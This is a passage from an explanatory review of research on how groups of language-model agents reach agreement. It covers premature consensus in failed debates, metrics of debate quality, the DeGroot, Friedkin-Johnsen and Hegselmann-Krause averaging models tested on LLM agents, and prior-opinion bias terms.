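Li and colleagues then checked whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them, on 18 of the tasks:

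| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them. The gains look larger than they would on the whole benchmark, where GPT-4.1 scored about 34 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55 per cent after ordinary discussion. Even compared with those scores, the short exchange of facts and objections would be a large improvement.

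Janis's advice to encourage objections had mixed results. Telling one agent to dissent raised GPT-4.1 groups' scores on the handwritten tasks from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash groups' scores from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent, perhaps because the Gemini groups were already exchanging their facts and the dissenter only interfered.

### Sorting 3,211 failed debates

In most debates all agents see the same question, and nobody has planted a decisive fact. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues classified how such debates fail. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight sets, including medical questions, financial calculations, ethical judgments and programming, using open models such as Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS in groups of mostly three, five or seven. Of the runs, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, 3,211 of them after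 more than one round.

Premature consensus appeared in 1,913 of the 3,211 traces, or 59.6 per cent. Pitre and colleagues distinguish four subtypes, and one trace can have several:

| Subtype | Traces |
|---|---|
| Agents agree because others agree, without checking | 1,053 |
| An early answer or a dominant agent fixes the group's course | 571 |
| Agents stop although evidence is missing or incomplete | 367 |
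| Apparent agreement hides a conflict that nobody resolved | 153 |

Language models assigned the labels. GPT-5.4-nano summarised and tagged each failed trace, with quoted evidence. It and GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the tags into categories, which the researchers cleaned up by hand. To check the labels, three annotators read 200 random traces. They first described the errors without seeing the categories, and 93.4 per cent of their descriptions fitted one of the detailed labels. They then applied the labels themselves. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the labels the annotators agreed on, where 1 means no missed or false labels.

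This label is broader than the test above because it applies whenever agents agree without checking, even if a check would not have changed the answer. Only 29 traces received the label for poor information sharing, so hidden facts like those in HiddenBench played little part.

Pitre and colleagues also report premature consensus in 20 per cent of 500 debates that ended correctly and 71 per cent of comparable failed debates. But the model that labelled the failed debates knew they had failed and was told to explain why, while the model that labelled the successful ones did not know the outcome. In another part of the study, a model labelled 152 pairs of debates without knowing any outcomes. Each pair had one right and one wrong debate on the same question. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split nearly evenly between right and wrong. This fairer comparison suggests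 that agreeing without checks is common in debates generally and is a weak sign that the answer is wrong.

Very early agreement is not a bad sign in itself. Groups whose agents agreed on their first, independent answers were right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for groups that went on to debate, presumably because the groups that agreed had easier questions.

### Measuring the discussion itself

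An earlier paper from the same university, Virginia Tech, measures the course of a debate without using the right answer. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, place each agent's stance on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Write $x_a^t$ for the stance of agent $a$ in round $t$, counting the first answers as round 1, and $q_a^t$ for a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, of how well the agent justified it. With $A$ agents and $T$ rounds, two of the measures are

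$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,\lvert x_a^t - x_a^{t-1}\rvert, \qquad \text{Asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log A}$$

Engagement is the average change of stance, weighted by its justification. Asymmetry is based on the entropy $H(p)$, where $p$ is each agent's share of the influence, counted from how often others move towards its previous stance. Entropy is highest when all agents have the same influence, which gives an asymmetry of 0. Asymmetry is 1 when one agent has all the influence. A third measure, responsiveness, measures whether agents move towards the rest of the group.

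*Balance* is meant to detect early collapse. If $\sigma_t$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the stances in round $t$, then

$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}} + \varepsilon}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right)$$

where $C_{\text{total}} = \sigma_1 - \sigma_T$ is the total fall in spread, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in a single round, $V$ the number of times the spread changes direction, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the spread falls from 1.6 to 0 in four equal steps, balance is 1 − 0.4/1.6 = 0.75. If it falls to 0 in one step, balance is 0.

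But a group can be right to agree in a single step. If the four village leaders reveal all their facts in their first messages and all choose North Hill in the next round, they have done everything right but score 0, because balance measures how suddenly a group agrees, not whether it has used what its members know.

The researchers tested the measures on debates among GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. When prompts made GPT-4o agents converge early, balance fell by 76 per cent and the other measures by 24 to 33 per cent. Annotators comparing pairs of debates on city planning and politics preferred the one with the higher average score in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. But their instructions told them to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are nearly the same qualities that the measures assess.

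On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the average engagement score correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, while whether the agents reached consensus correlated with it at 0.17 to 0.20. Among groups that started with a wrong majority, those with high engagement scores reached the right answer 74 per cent of the time and those with low scores 40 per cent. Part of this difference comes from how engagement is scored, because a group can only correct a wrong majority if agents change their answers, and those changes raise the score.

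### Is it only shared error?

Apparent groupthink among copies of one model may only be shared errors that each copy would make without any discussion.

HiddenBench shows that some groups fail because their agents don't share all the facts they hold. A single agent with all the facts usually answers correctly, and so do groups when every agent has to reveal its facts, so neither ignorance nor bad reasoning about the facts explains most of the groups' errors. Human groups also lose accuracy on these tasks, even though people are not copies of one another. Copies of a model may still share a habit of leaving out the same kinds of fact. A better discussion procedure can correct that habit, but not a mistake that every copy makes with all the facts in view.

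The objection is much harder to answer for the 1,913 traces. An early answer that "fixes the group's course" may just be the answer the model tends to give. Same-model teams failed to recover from mistakes more often than mixed teams. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to shared blind spots, but the two kinds of team worked on different questions. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to give a single agent everything the group had and see how often it avoided the group's error.

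The evidence that groups stop too soon is stronger than the evidence for Janis's explanation, that they strive for unanimity. Li and colleagues varied the tone of discussion for GPT-4.1 on the three handwritten tasks. Instructions to be cooperative left accuracy at 20 to 24 per cent, and instructions to be conflictual or very conflictual never produced a correct majority. Asking agents to share all their information helped more than any change of tone. Three tasks and one model are limited evidence, but if the groups failed only because they were too polite, telling them to argue should have helped.

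## Models in which agents average their neighbours' opinions

An agent either chooses answer B on a multiple-choice question or doesn't, but it can agree more or less strongly with a proposal to spend a town's money on rail rather than roads. A group discussing such a proposal can settle on a position that no agent held at the start. Researchers usually represent each opinion as a number from 0 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely for) and borrow models of human groups in which people repeatedly average the opinions around them. If language-model agents did the same, their agreement would be easy to interpret, because the final opinion would be a weighted average of the initial ones and could be calculated without running the discussion.

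### Three averaging rules

In the *DeGroot model*, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, agent $i$ gives a weight $w_{ij}$ to every agent $j$ that it hears, including itself. Its weights add up to 1, and its next opinion is the weighted average:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

If three agents hold opinions 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and each gives weight 0.6 to its own opinion and 0.2 to each of the others, the first agent moves to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. The third moves to 0.34 and the second stays at 0.5. The outer opinions are now 0.16 from the middle instead of 0.4, so the disagreement has shrunk to 40% of its original size. It shrinks by the same factor in every later round, and all three opinions approach 0.5.

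That factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, written $\lambda_2$, which measures how fast the most persistent disagreement fades. The number of rounds in which disagreement halves is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln |\lambda_2|}$$

If 20 agents all hear one another and each keeps weight 0.8 on its own opinion, disagreement halves about every three rounds. If the same agents are arranged in a ring and each hears only the one before it, disagreement takes almost 90 rounds to halve.

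The weights also determine the group's final opinion, $\sum_j \pi_j x_j(0)$, where $\pi_j$ is agent $j$'s *centrality*, its share of the influence in the network. In the example each share is one third. If the first agent instead keeps weight 0.8 on its own opinion and gives 0.1 to each of the others, its share rises to one half and the group settles at 0.6. The final opinion moves towards that of the agent that gives the least weight to the others, whether or not that agent knows more.

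Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness in 1990. In the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, each agent keeps a weight $s_i$ on its own first opinion for as long as the discussion lasts:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + s_i\, x_i(0)$$

With a stubbornness of 0.2, the three agents' opinions stop changing when an outer agent's distance $d$ from the middle satisfies $d = 0.8 \times 0.4\,d + 0.2 \times 0.4$. This gives $d \approx 0.12$, so the opinions settle near 0.62, 0.50 and 0.38 and never reach consensus.

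The *Hegselmann-Krause model* of 2002, the best-known model of *bounded confidence*, has agents ignore opinions that are too far from their own. In round $t$, let $C_i$ be the set of agents, including agent $i$ itself, whose opinions lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of its own, and let $n_i$ be their number. The agent takes their plain average:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \frac{x_j(t)}{n_i}$$

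With $\epsilon = 0.35$, none of the three agents listens to any other, so their opinions stay the same. With $\epsilon = 0.45$, they agree after two rounds.

| Round | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen, stubbornness 0.2 | Hegselmann-Krause, $\epsilon = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.66, 0.50, 0.34 | 0.71, 0.50, 0.29 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.50, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
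| Eventually | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.50, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

*On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) notes that opinions in the Hegselmann-Krause model always stop changing after a finite number of rounds, and that any remaining camps are more than $\epsilon$ apart. In a closely related model, random pairs of agents meet and move towards each other if their opinions are within $\epsilon$. For opinions between 0 and 1, *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020) reports that these agents reach consensus when $\epsilon$ is above 0.5, and that the number of camps is roughly $1/(2\epsilon)$.

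Under all three rules a new opinion is an average of earlier ones, so no agent can move outside the range of the starting opinions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested whether real discussions stay within this range. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their probabilities over five rounds, each seeing one neighbour's previous answer. Across 90 discussions with three open models, the probability of the correct disease repeatedly rose above the highest value any agent started with, most strikingly with Llama-3.1-70B.

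Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to the model's own hidden opinion, which keeps pulling on each agent. Moving outside the range of initial opinions isn't always a mistake, though. Three agents that are each 70 per cent sure on the basis of independent evidence should together be about 93 per cent sure, whereas averaging would leave them at 70. Copies of one model seldom have independent evidence, so the same jump would usually be overconfidence.

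### Agents that exchange numbers

The averaging rules predicted agents' behaviour well in an early test where the opinions were numbers. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, gave each GPT-3.5 agent a random number from 0 to 100 and asked the group to agree on one number, without suggesting how. Most agents moved to the average of the current numbers. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the groups usually ended close to the average of their starting numbers, and larger groups ended closer.

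The exceptions also fit the theory. When a prompt made one of two agents stubborn, the other moved to its number, and several stubborn agents in a group of ten could split the group into clusters. Two "suggestible" agents sometimes adopted each other's number in every round and so kept swapping indefinitely, as the DeGroot model predicts when neither agent puts any weight on its own opinion.

The test was easy for the models because an agent can calculate the average of 20 and 60 and has no reason to think one number is truer than the other. It is much less clear what the average of two paragraphs about Bitcoin would be.

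### Turning text into a number

When agents write messages, researchers have to turn each message into a number before they can test any of these rules. Some ask another language model to grade the message. Others use a *sentiment classifier*, a program that judges whether a text sounds positive or negative. This works for measuring what someone thinks of a person, but "I'm delighted that the town is banning vaping" sounds positive even though the writer opposes vaping. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured how much more closely a message resembled a text arguing for the proposition than one arguing against it. A simpler approach is to have the agents report probabilities, though those reports are also generated text.

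Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured how much distortion writing and reading add. They stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. When an agent spoke, the model turned its number into a short comment, then read the comment in a separate call and converted it back into a number. Every listener's opinion moved towards that second number by a fixed formula. Twenty agents, all hearing one another, discussed rail versus roads in an invented town for 20 rounds. Since the arithmetic was exact, any large departure from the theory had to come from writing or reading the comments.

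The numbers read from the comments followed the speakers' actual opinions closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the four models tested. Even so, when the agents were easily swayed and their opinions averaged 0.50 at the start, the groups often finished somewhere else:

| Model | Where the group agreed | What happened to opinions on the way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | Exaggerated in both directions |
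| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 | Exaggerated in both directions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 | Exaggerated only on the side of roads |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.01 | All shifted towards roads |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, an opinion of 0.35 reached the listeners as 0.24. Errors in both directions mostly cancel out, but errors in one direction accumulate from round to round. Correlation cannot reveal such a bias, because readings that are always slightly too low can still correlate perfectly with the truth. Correcting the model's overconfidence did not help, because the correction treats both sides alike.

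When Akbar and colleagues made some agents stubborn, the final opinions closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen prediction in all four models. The pull back to the stubborn agents' first opinions stopped errors from accumulating. The match is little evidence of how language models revise opinions on their own, because the researchers had built the Friedkin-Johnsen rule into the agents.

In most other experiments, the agents read one another's messages directly, and a program scores the messages only for the researchers' analysis. Scoring errors therefore distort the researchers' measurements without affecting the discussion. A model's tendency to write comments that favour one side does affect the discussion, because the other agents read those comments. Akbar and colleagues measured the two kinds of error together, so their results don't show how large each is.

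### Twenty agents over eighty rounds

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the DeGroot model on language-model agents. It covers 764 experiments, most of them with 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds. The agents discussed eight contested topics, including Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. The first prompt told each agent to be for, neutral or against, and the agents then read their neighbours' messages in a network, usually a random one. GPT-5-nano graded every message from −3 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

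The prompts also specified the weights. "Self-confident" agents were to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.80 and "open-minded" agents 0.60, with the remainder shared among their neighbours. Yazici and colleagues could therefore calculate the DeGroot prediction in advance, without fitting anything to the results.

The model predicted the speed of convergence accurately. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of opinions fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 110 experiments with different networks and weights, the time disagreement took to halve closely followed the formula based on $\lambda_2$. Part of this agreement came from the instructions, which told open-minded agents to "take other participants' opinions for granted". When the researchers removed the stated weights but kept the two characters, the average final spread was 0.165, compared with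 0.083 with the weights.

The DeGroot model failed to predict the final opinions, which were typically 0.32 away from the predicted end point on a scale 1 wide. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the model predicted the right category 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

That comparison makes the model look slightly worse than it is. An average of 20 opinions drawn evenly from 0, 0.5 and 1 nearly always lies close to 0.5, so the model must have predicted a neutral group in most runs. The score of 32 per cent therefore means mainly that about a third of the groups ended up neutral. A further 150 experiments give better evidence because they started with a large majority on one side, which under the DeGroot model should nearly always decide the outcome. Groups that began against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups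 that began in favour could still end up against. The pattern was reversed for veganism.

An averaging model can predict the speed of agreement accurately and still get the end point wrong. Suppose that the three agents in the first example average as before, but something also adds 0.05 to every opinion in each round. After one round, their opinions are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.39. The gap between the highest and the lowest has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.32, as it would have without the push, but the average has risen by 0.05. A push that affects every agent equally changes where the group ends up but not how fast it agrees. The network can therefore determine how fast such agents agree even if it has little effect on what they agree on.

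### Groups that seem to average

Two other studies of 2026 report that averaging models fit well. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, who are not the researchers behind Minority Sentinel, had five agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. They chose an invented person so that the models would know nothing about him. A sentiment classifier trained on tweets scored the messages. The researchers then searched for the weights and stubbornness that best reproduced each discussion, by minimising the total squared error of the predictions from one round to the next:

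$$\min_{w,\,s}\;\sum_{t}\sum_i \Big(x_i(t+1) - \hat{x}_i(t+1)\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i(t+1)$ is the value the DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen formula gives for agent $i$ after round $t$. When all agents were copies of one language model, the DeGroot model's total error ranged from 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 to 1.10 for Mistral Large. He et al. conclude that the discussions largely follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except among Mistral Large agents.

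The DeGroot model is the Friedkin-Johnsen model with stubbornness set to zero, so it can't fit the same data better. Its error was still lower for all five language models, because He and colleagues ran separate discussions for the two cases, and the prompt kept the agent's first opinion only in the Friedkin-Johnsen discussions. Comparing the errors therefore doesn't show which model describes agents better.

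The fitted weights are also hard to interpret. In a group of five different models, DeepSeek V3 appeared to give Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.76 in the DeGroot discussion and 0 in the Friedkin-Johnsen one. He and colleagues describe these weights as trust between models, but the weights come from a single set of starting opinions, and such a large change suggests that they reflect one conversation more than a lasting relationship.

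Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on six newer language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Groups of four to eight agents answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and about which software tool suits a request. In each of ten rounds, the agents reported a probability for every option. One agent in each group was told to defend a wrong answer throughout.

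They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (x - \hat{x})^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}$$

The model reproduced complete discussions with an $R^2$ between 0.85 and 0.98, depending on the language model and the question set. Such a fit could mean only that the formula is flexible, so Abedini and colleagues also fitted it to the rounds up to round 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, with an $R^2$ between 0.77 and 0.97. This test is stricter than that of He and colleagues, who fitted and judged the model on the same discussion.

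### What could account for the disagreement

The studies differ in nearly every way that might affect how well the models fit, and Probine and colleagues point out that the successful fits come from small groups. Group size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, since the averaging rules don't depend on it.

The topic is a more likely explanation. Models were trained on a great deal of text about Bitcoin and none about the invented Noah, so they may lean one way on Bitcoin but not on Noah. An invented topic gives only partial protection, though, since two of the four models in the rail-or-roads discussions still drifted far from the starting average.

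Any bias would move the group further in a longer discussion. A bias of 0.005 per round moves a group by 0.1 in 20 rounds and by 0.4 in 80. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) argues mathematically that a small bias in each exchange eventually determines where a population ends up, and that its starting opinions affect only how long it takes to get there. A discussion of 10 or 20 rounds may end before this effect is visible.

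Yazici and colleagues also fixed the weights beforehand and predicted a result 80 rounds away, whereas He and colleagues chose the weights afterwards and predicted one round at a time, which makes a small, steady push much harder to detect. Once a group has agreed, any set of weights predicts the next round perfectly, because every weighted average of identical opinions is that same opinion. A very small error from a group that agrees quickly and then repeats itself for 15 rounds is therefore weak evidence of how the group reached agreement.

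Scoring opinions instead of changes in opinion has a similar effect. Suppose one agent moves from 0.90 to 0.88 and another from 0.10 to 0.14. The prediction that neither moves gets an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the opinions, because the two agents are far apart and hardly move, but −0.11 for the changes. Pokharel and Dantu scored the changes for this reason. The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models had an average $R^2$ of 0.12 to 0.37 on the discussions used to fit them and 0.04 to 0.13 on held-out discussions. These figures come from a different task and different models, so they don't refute the result of Abedini and colleagues, whose high scores are for the opinions themselves. That study's main results do not compare the averaging rule with the prediction that nobody moves after round 7, which would show how much the rule adds.

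The agent that defended a wrong answer probably also helped. It stayed close to its first opinion and pulled the others towards it, as the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes. A group without such an agent may behave differently.

The prompts in some of these studies also came close to asking for an average. Yazici and colleagues gave their agents explicit weights, and He and colleagues told theirs to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions. Even so, the agents in the Yazici study didn't finish at the average of their starting opinions. There is still no comparison that starts the same agents from lopsided majorities on both an invented topic and a familiar one, and predicts the end point in each case before the discussion begins.

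## The pull of a model's own prior opinion

Copies of one model could all reach the same position without persuading one another. If training has left the model with a view on Bitcoin, for example, each copy may drift back to that view whatever opinion the experimenter assigned to it, and the transcript will still look as if the copies had persuaded one another. On this account, the model's *prior opinion*, the position it drifts to because of its training, determines the group's final position, and peers have less influence than they seem to.

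*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang et al., 2024) gave an early sign of such drift in a group of ten GPT-3.5 agents. According to later papers, the agents converged on the scientifically accurate position and stayed divided only when a prompt told them to favour evidence for what they already believed. A group that returns to what its model learned in training will be accurate only on topics where that training was accurate.

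### Averaging with a bias term

The Friedkin-Johnsen model needs only one more term to include a prior opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_{avg}\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \lambda_0\, x_i(0) + \lambda_b\, b, \qquad \lambda_{avg}+\lambda_0+\lambda_b = 1$$

All copies share the prior opinion $b$, which has weight $\lambda_b$. The weight $\lambda_0$ is the usual stubbornness. "Bias" here means a constant pull in one direction, not a prejudice.

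The three agents again start at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and weight one another as before. Each agent's new opinion is now 0.7 times the weighted average of the agents' opinions, plus 0.1 times its own initial opinion, plus 0.2 times the model's prior opinion, which is 0.9. In round 1 the first agent moves to 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
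| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Eventually | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The final average depends only on the starting average $\bar{x}(0)$, the prior opinion and their two weights:

$$\bar{x}(\infty) = \frac{\lambda_0\,\bar{x}(0) + \lambda_b\, b}{\lambda_0+\lambda_b} = \frac{0.1\times 0.5 + 0.2\times 0.9}{0.3} \approx 0.77$$

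The weight on averaging does not affect the agents' average final opinion. If the agents could not see one another's opinions, and each gave the 0.7 to its own latest opinion instead, they would finish at 0.90, 0.77 and 0.63, and the average would still be 0.77. In this example, the peers only narrow the gap between the highest and lowest opinions from 0.27 to 0.11. (The averages match exactly only if the agents have equal influence. If one had more, its starting opinion would count for more.) With no weight on initial opinions, all three agents would end at 0.9 whether or not they saw one another's opinions.

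Such a pull may be what made the DeGroot model miss the end points in the Yazici study.

### Thirty agents on three contested topics

Probine and colleagues tested which parts of this rule are needed to predict actual discussions between agents. They had groups of 30 copies of a small open model (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B or Gemma-3-4B) discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. The agents were connected in random networks that had no structure, a few well-connected hubs or separate communities. Before each post, an agent read up to ten of its neighbours' posts, and its prompt restated its assigned starting stance. For each model and topic, the researchers fitted the rules to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others.

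The errors below are the gaps between the predicted and actual average opinion, summed over about ten time steps. Opinions are on a scale from −1 to 1. The last two columns are the weights that the fullest version of the rule gave to neighbours and to the prior opinion.

| Model and topic | Averaging only | With stubbornness and bias | Same, without neighbours | Weight on neighbours | Weight on prior |
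|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, climate | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Llama, gun control | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Llama, vaccines | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, climate | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, gun control | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, vaccines | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, climate | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
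| Gemma, gun control | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gemma, vaccines | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The bias term cut the error by 81 to 88 per cent for Llama and by 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen. For Gemma, it cut the error by between 14 per cent on climate change and 85 per cent on vaccines. Adding stubbornness without a bias term hardly helped, and neither did giving like-minded neighbours more weight. A further test with 60 Llama agents gave similar results.

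Removing the neighbours from the rule changed the error in the average opinion by less than 5 per cent in every row. This alone is weak evidence that neighbours have little influence, because peers may leave the average unchanged, as the three-agent example shows. But Probine and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of predicted opinions with the real one, and removing the neighbours changed that result by less than 2 per cent. Peers did matter in some cases, such as gun control, where Gemma agents gave their neighbours about as much weight as the prior.

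Probine and colleagues fitted the rule without neighbours to discussions in which every agent could read its neighbours' posts. The rule's success means that one can predict the group's opinions without knowing who read whom, but not that the agents would have moved the same way without reading each other's posts. When a group is drifting together, a pull towards one's neighbours and a pull towards a fixed opinion look much alike.

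The fitted $b$ also may not be an opinion. All nine values were between 0.35 and 0.85, on the side of agreeing with the statement. The models may have leaned that way on all three topics, but a tendency to agree with whatever statement they receive would produce the same pattern. An error in scoring would too. When the researchers rated 100 of the climate posts by hand, they found the automatic scores noisier for sceptical posts than for strongly agreeing ones. They rightly describe the bias term as a modelling component that may mix several such effects.

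The weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompt repeated the assigned stance before every post. If an agent is told that it is "completely opposed" to a statement and then drifts towards agreeing with it, it may have stopped playing the part rather than changed its mind.

### Ending up beyond every starting opinion

With a bias term, agents can also end up outside the range of their starting opinions, which is impossible with averaging alone. For example, with the same weights and the same prior of 0.9, three agents that start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 all finish above 0.75.

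Pokharel and Dantu explain their medical discussions this way. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the agents' probability for the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. In about three quarters of the runs of each model, some agent's probability for the correct disease went at least 0.02 beyond the starting range. It went more than 0.10 beyond that range in 77 per cent of runs with Llama, 23 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent with gpt-oss-20b.

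Their rule describes the change in an agent's opinion from one round to the next:

$$x_i(t+1) - x_i(t) = \alpha\,\big(x_j(t) - x_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\,\big(b_i - x_i(t)\big)$$

Agent $j$ is the one neighbour whose answer agent $i$ reads, $\alpha$ is the pull of that neighbour, and $b_i$ is the *hidden anchor*, a probability for each of the 42 possible diseases. The anchor is unobserved, so Pokharel and Dantu estimate it from the discussions. They treat the product $\beta_i b_i$ as a single unknown constant, which makes the equation linear, and estimate it together with $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ by ordinary least squares. Dividing the constant by $\beta_i$ gives the anchor. For example, if the constant for a disease is 0.24 and $\beta_i$ is 0.3, the anchor for that disease is 0.8. They then adjust the results to form valid probabilities. When $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the division magnifies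 small errors and the anchor is unreliable.

Because a rule with this many free numbers will always fit past data better than a simpler one, Pokharel and Dantu also tested it on new data. Each case had three runs, and they fitted the rules to two of them and predicted the changes of opinion in the remaining one:

| Model | $R^2$, averaging | $R^2$, with stubbornness | $R^2$, with hidden anchor | Cases in which the anchor rule did best |
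|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

Llama's anchors carried over to new runs, but those for gpt-oss made the predictions much worse than assuming that every change equals the average change. The anchors pulled about equally hard in all three models, but Llama's were typically 0.33 outside the range of starting opinions, compared with only about 0.10 for the other two. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the positive result rests on one model and that they inferred the anchor rather than finding it inside the model.

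Calling the anchor a belief raises a further difficulty. Probine and colleagues assigned opinions to their agents, so the model's own view could easily differ from the starting one. Pokharel and Dantu's agents diagnosed independently in round 0, so if the anchor were simply what the model believed, their first answers should already have reflected it.

Mutual confirmation could account for the rise instead. In the COVID run, the three agents began with almost identical probabilities, so the neighbour term in the equation was close to zero, and nearly any rise would appear in the fit as an effect of the anchor. But an agent may become more confident because it reads a neighbour's diagnosis that matches its own, which is peer influence. Asking the same agent to reconsider five times without a neighbour would separate the two explanations, but the study includes no such run.

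Whatever the anchors are, they do not reliably lead groups to the correct diagnosis. Groups ranked the correct disease first in 43 per cent of runs with Llama, the model with the strongest evidence for an anchor, and in 57 per cent with each of the other models.

### A view on the topic, or a habit of agreeing

A positive bias term could reflect either a view on vaccines or a tendency to agree. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking about every statement in both plain and negated form. A model that considers vaccinations necessary for public health should agree with the plain statement and disagree with its negation, while a model that tends to agree will lean towards yes on both.

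Pairs of agents discussed each of 12 statements for five rounds, starting from every combination of opinions on a scale from −2 to 2. After each round the researchers asked both agents for their opinion in a query that the agents' later prompts did not include. They then modelled the average change of opinion as a sum of four pulls:

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta_{topic}\,(\pm b - x_i) + \beta_{agree}\,(2 - x_i) + \beta_{anchor}\,(x_1(0) - x_i)$$

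The topic term pulls towards the model's view $b$, which changes sign when the statement is negated, while the agreement term always pulls towards 2. The last term applies only to the agent that speaks second and pulls it towards the first speaker's opening opinion. (This *anchoring* is unrelated to the hidden anchors above.) Each pull fades over the rounds at its own rate.

In all six models, the topic term alone explained more of the changes than any other single term, and interaction between the agents usually came second. The agreement term varied widely. It was about as large as the topic term in Llama-3.1-8B, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative in Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to disagree. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok, interaction tended to have a larger effect than the topic term. Those two models also changed their opinions least, so the larger share for interaction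 comes partly from weak biases and is not evidence that their peers moved them much.

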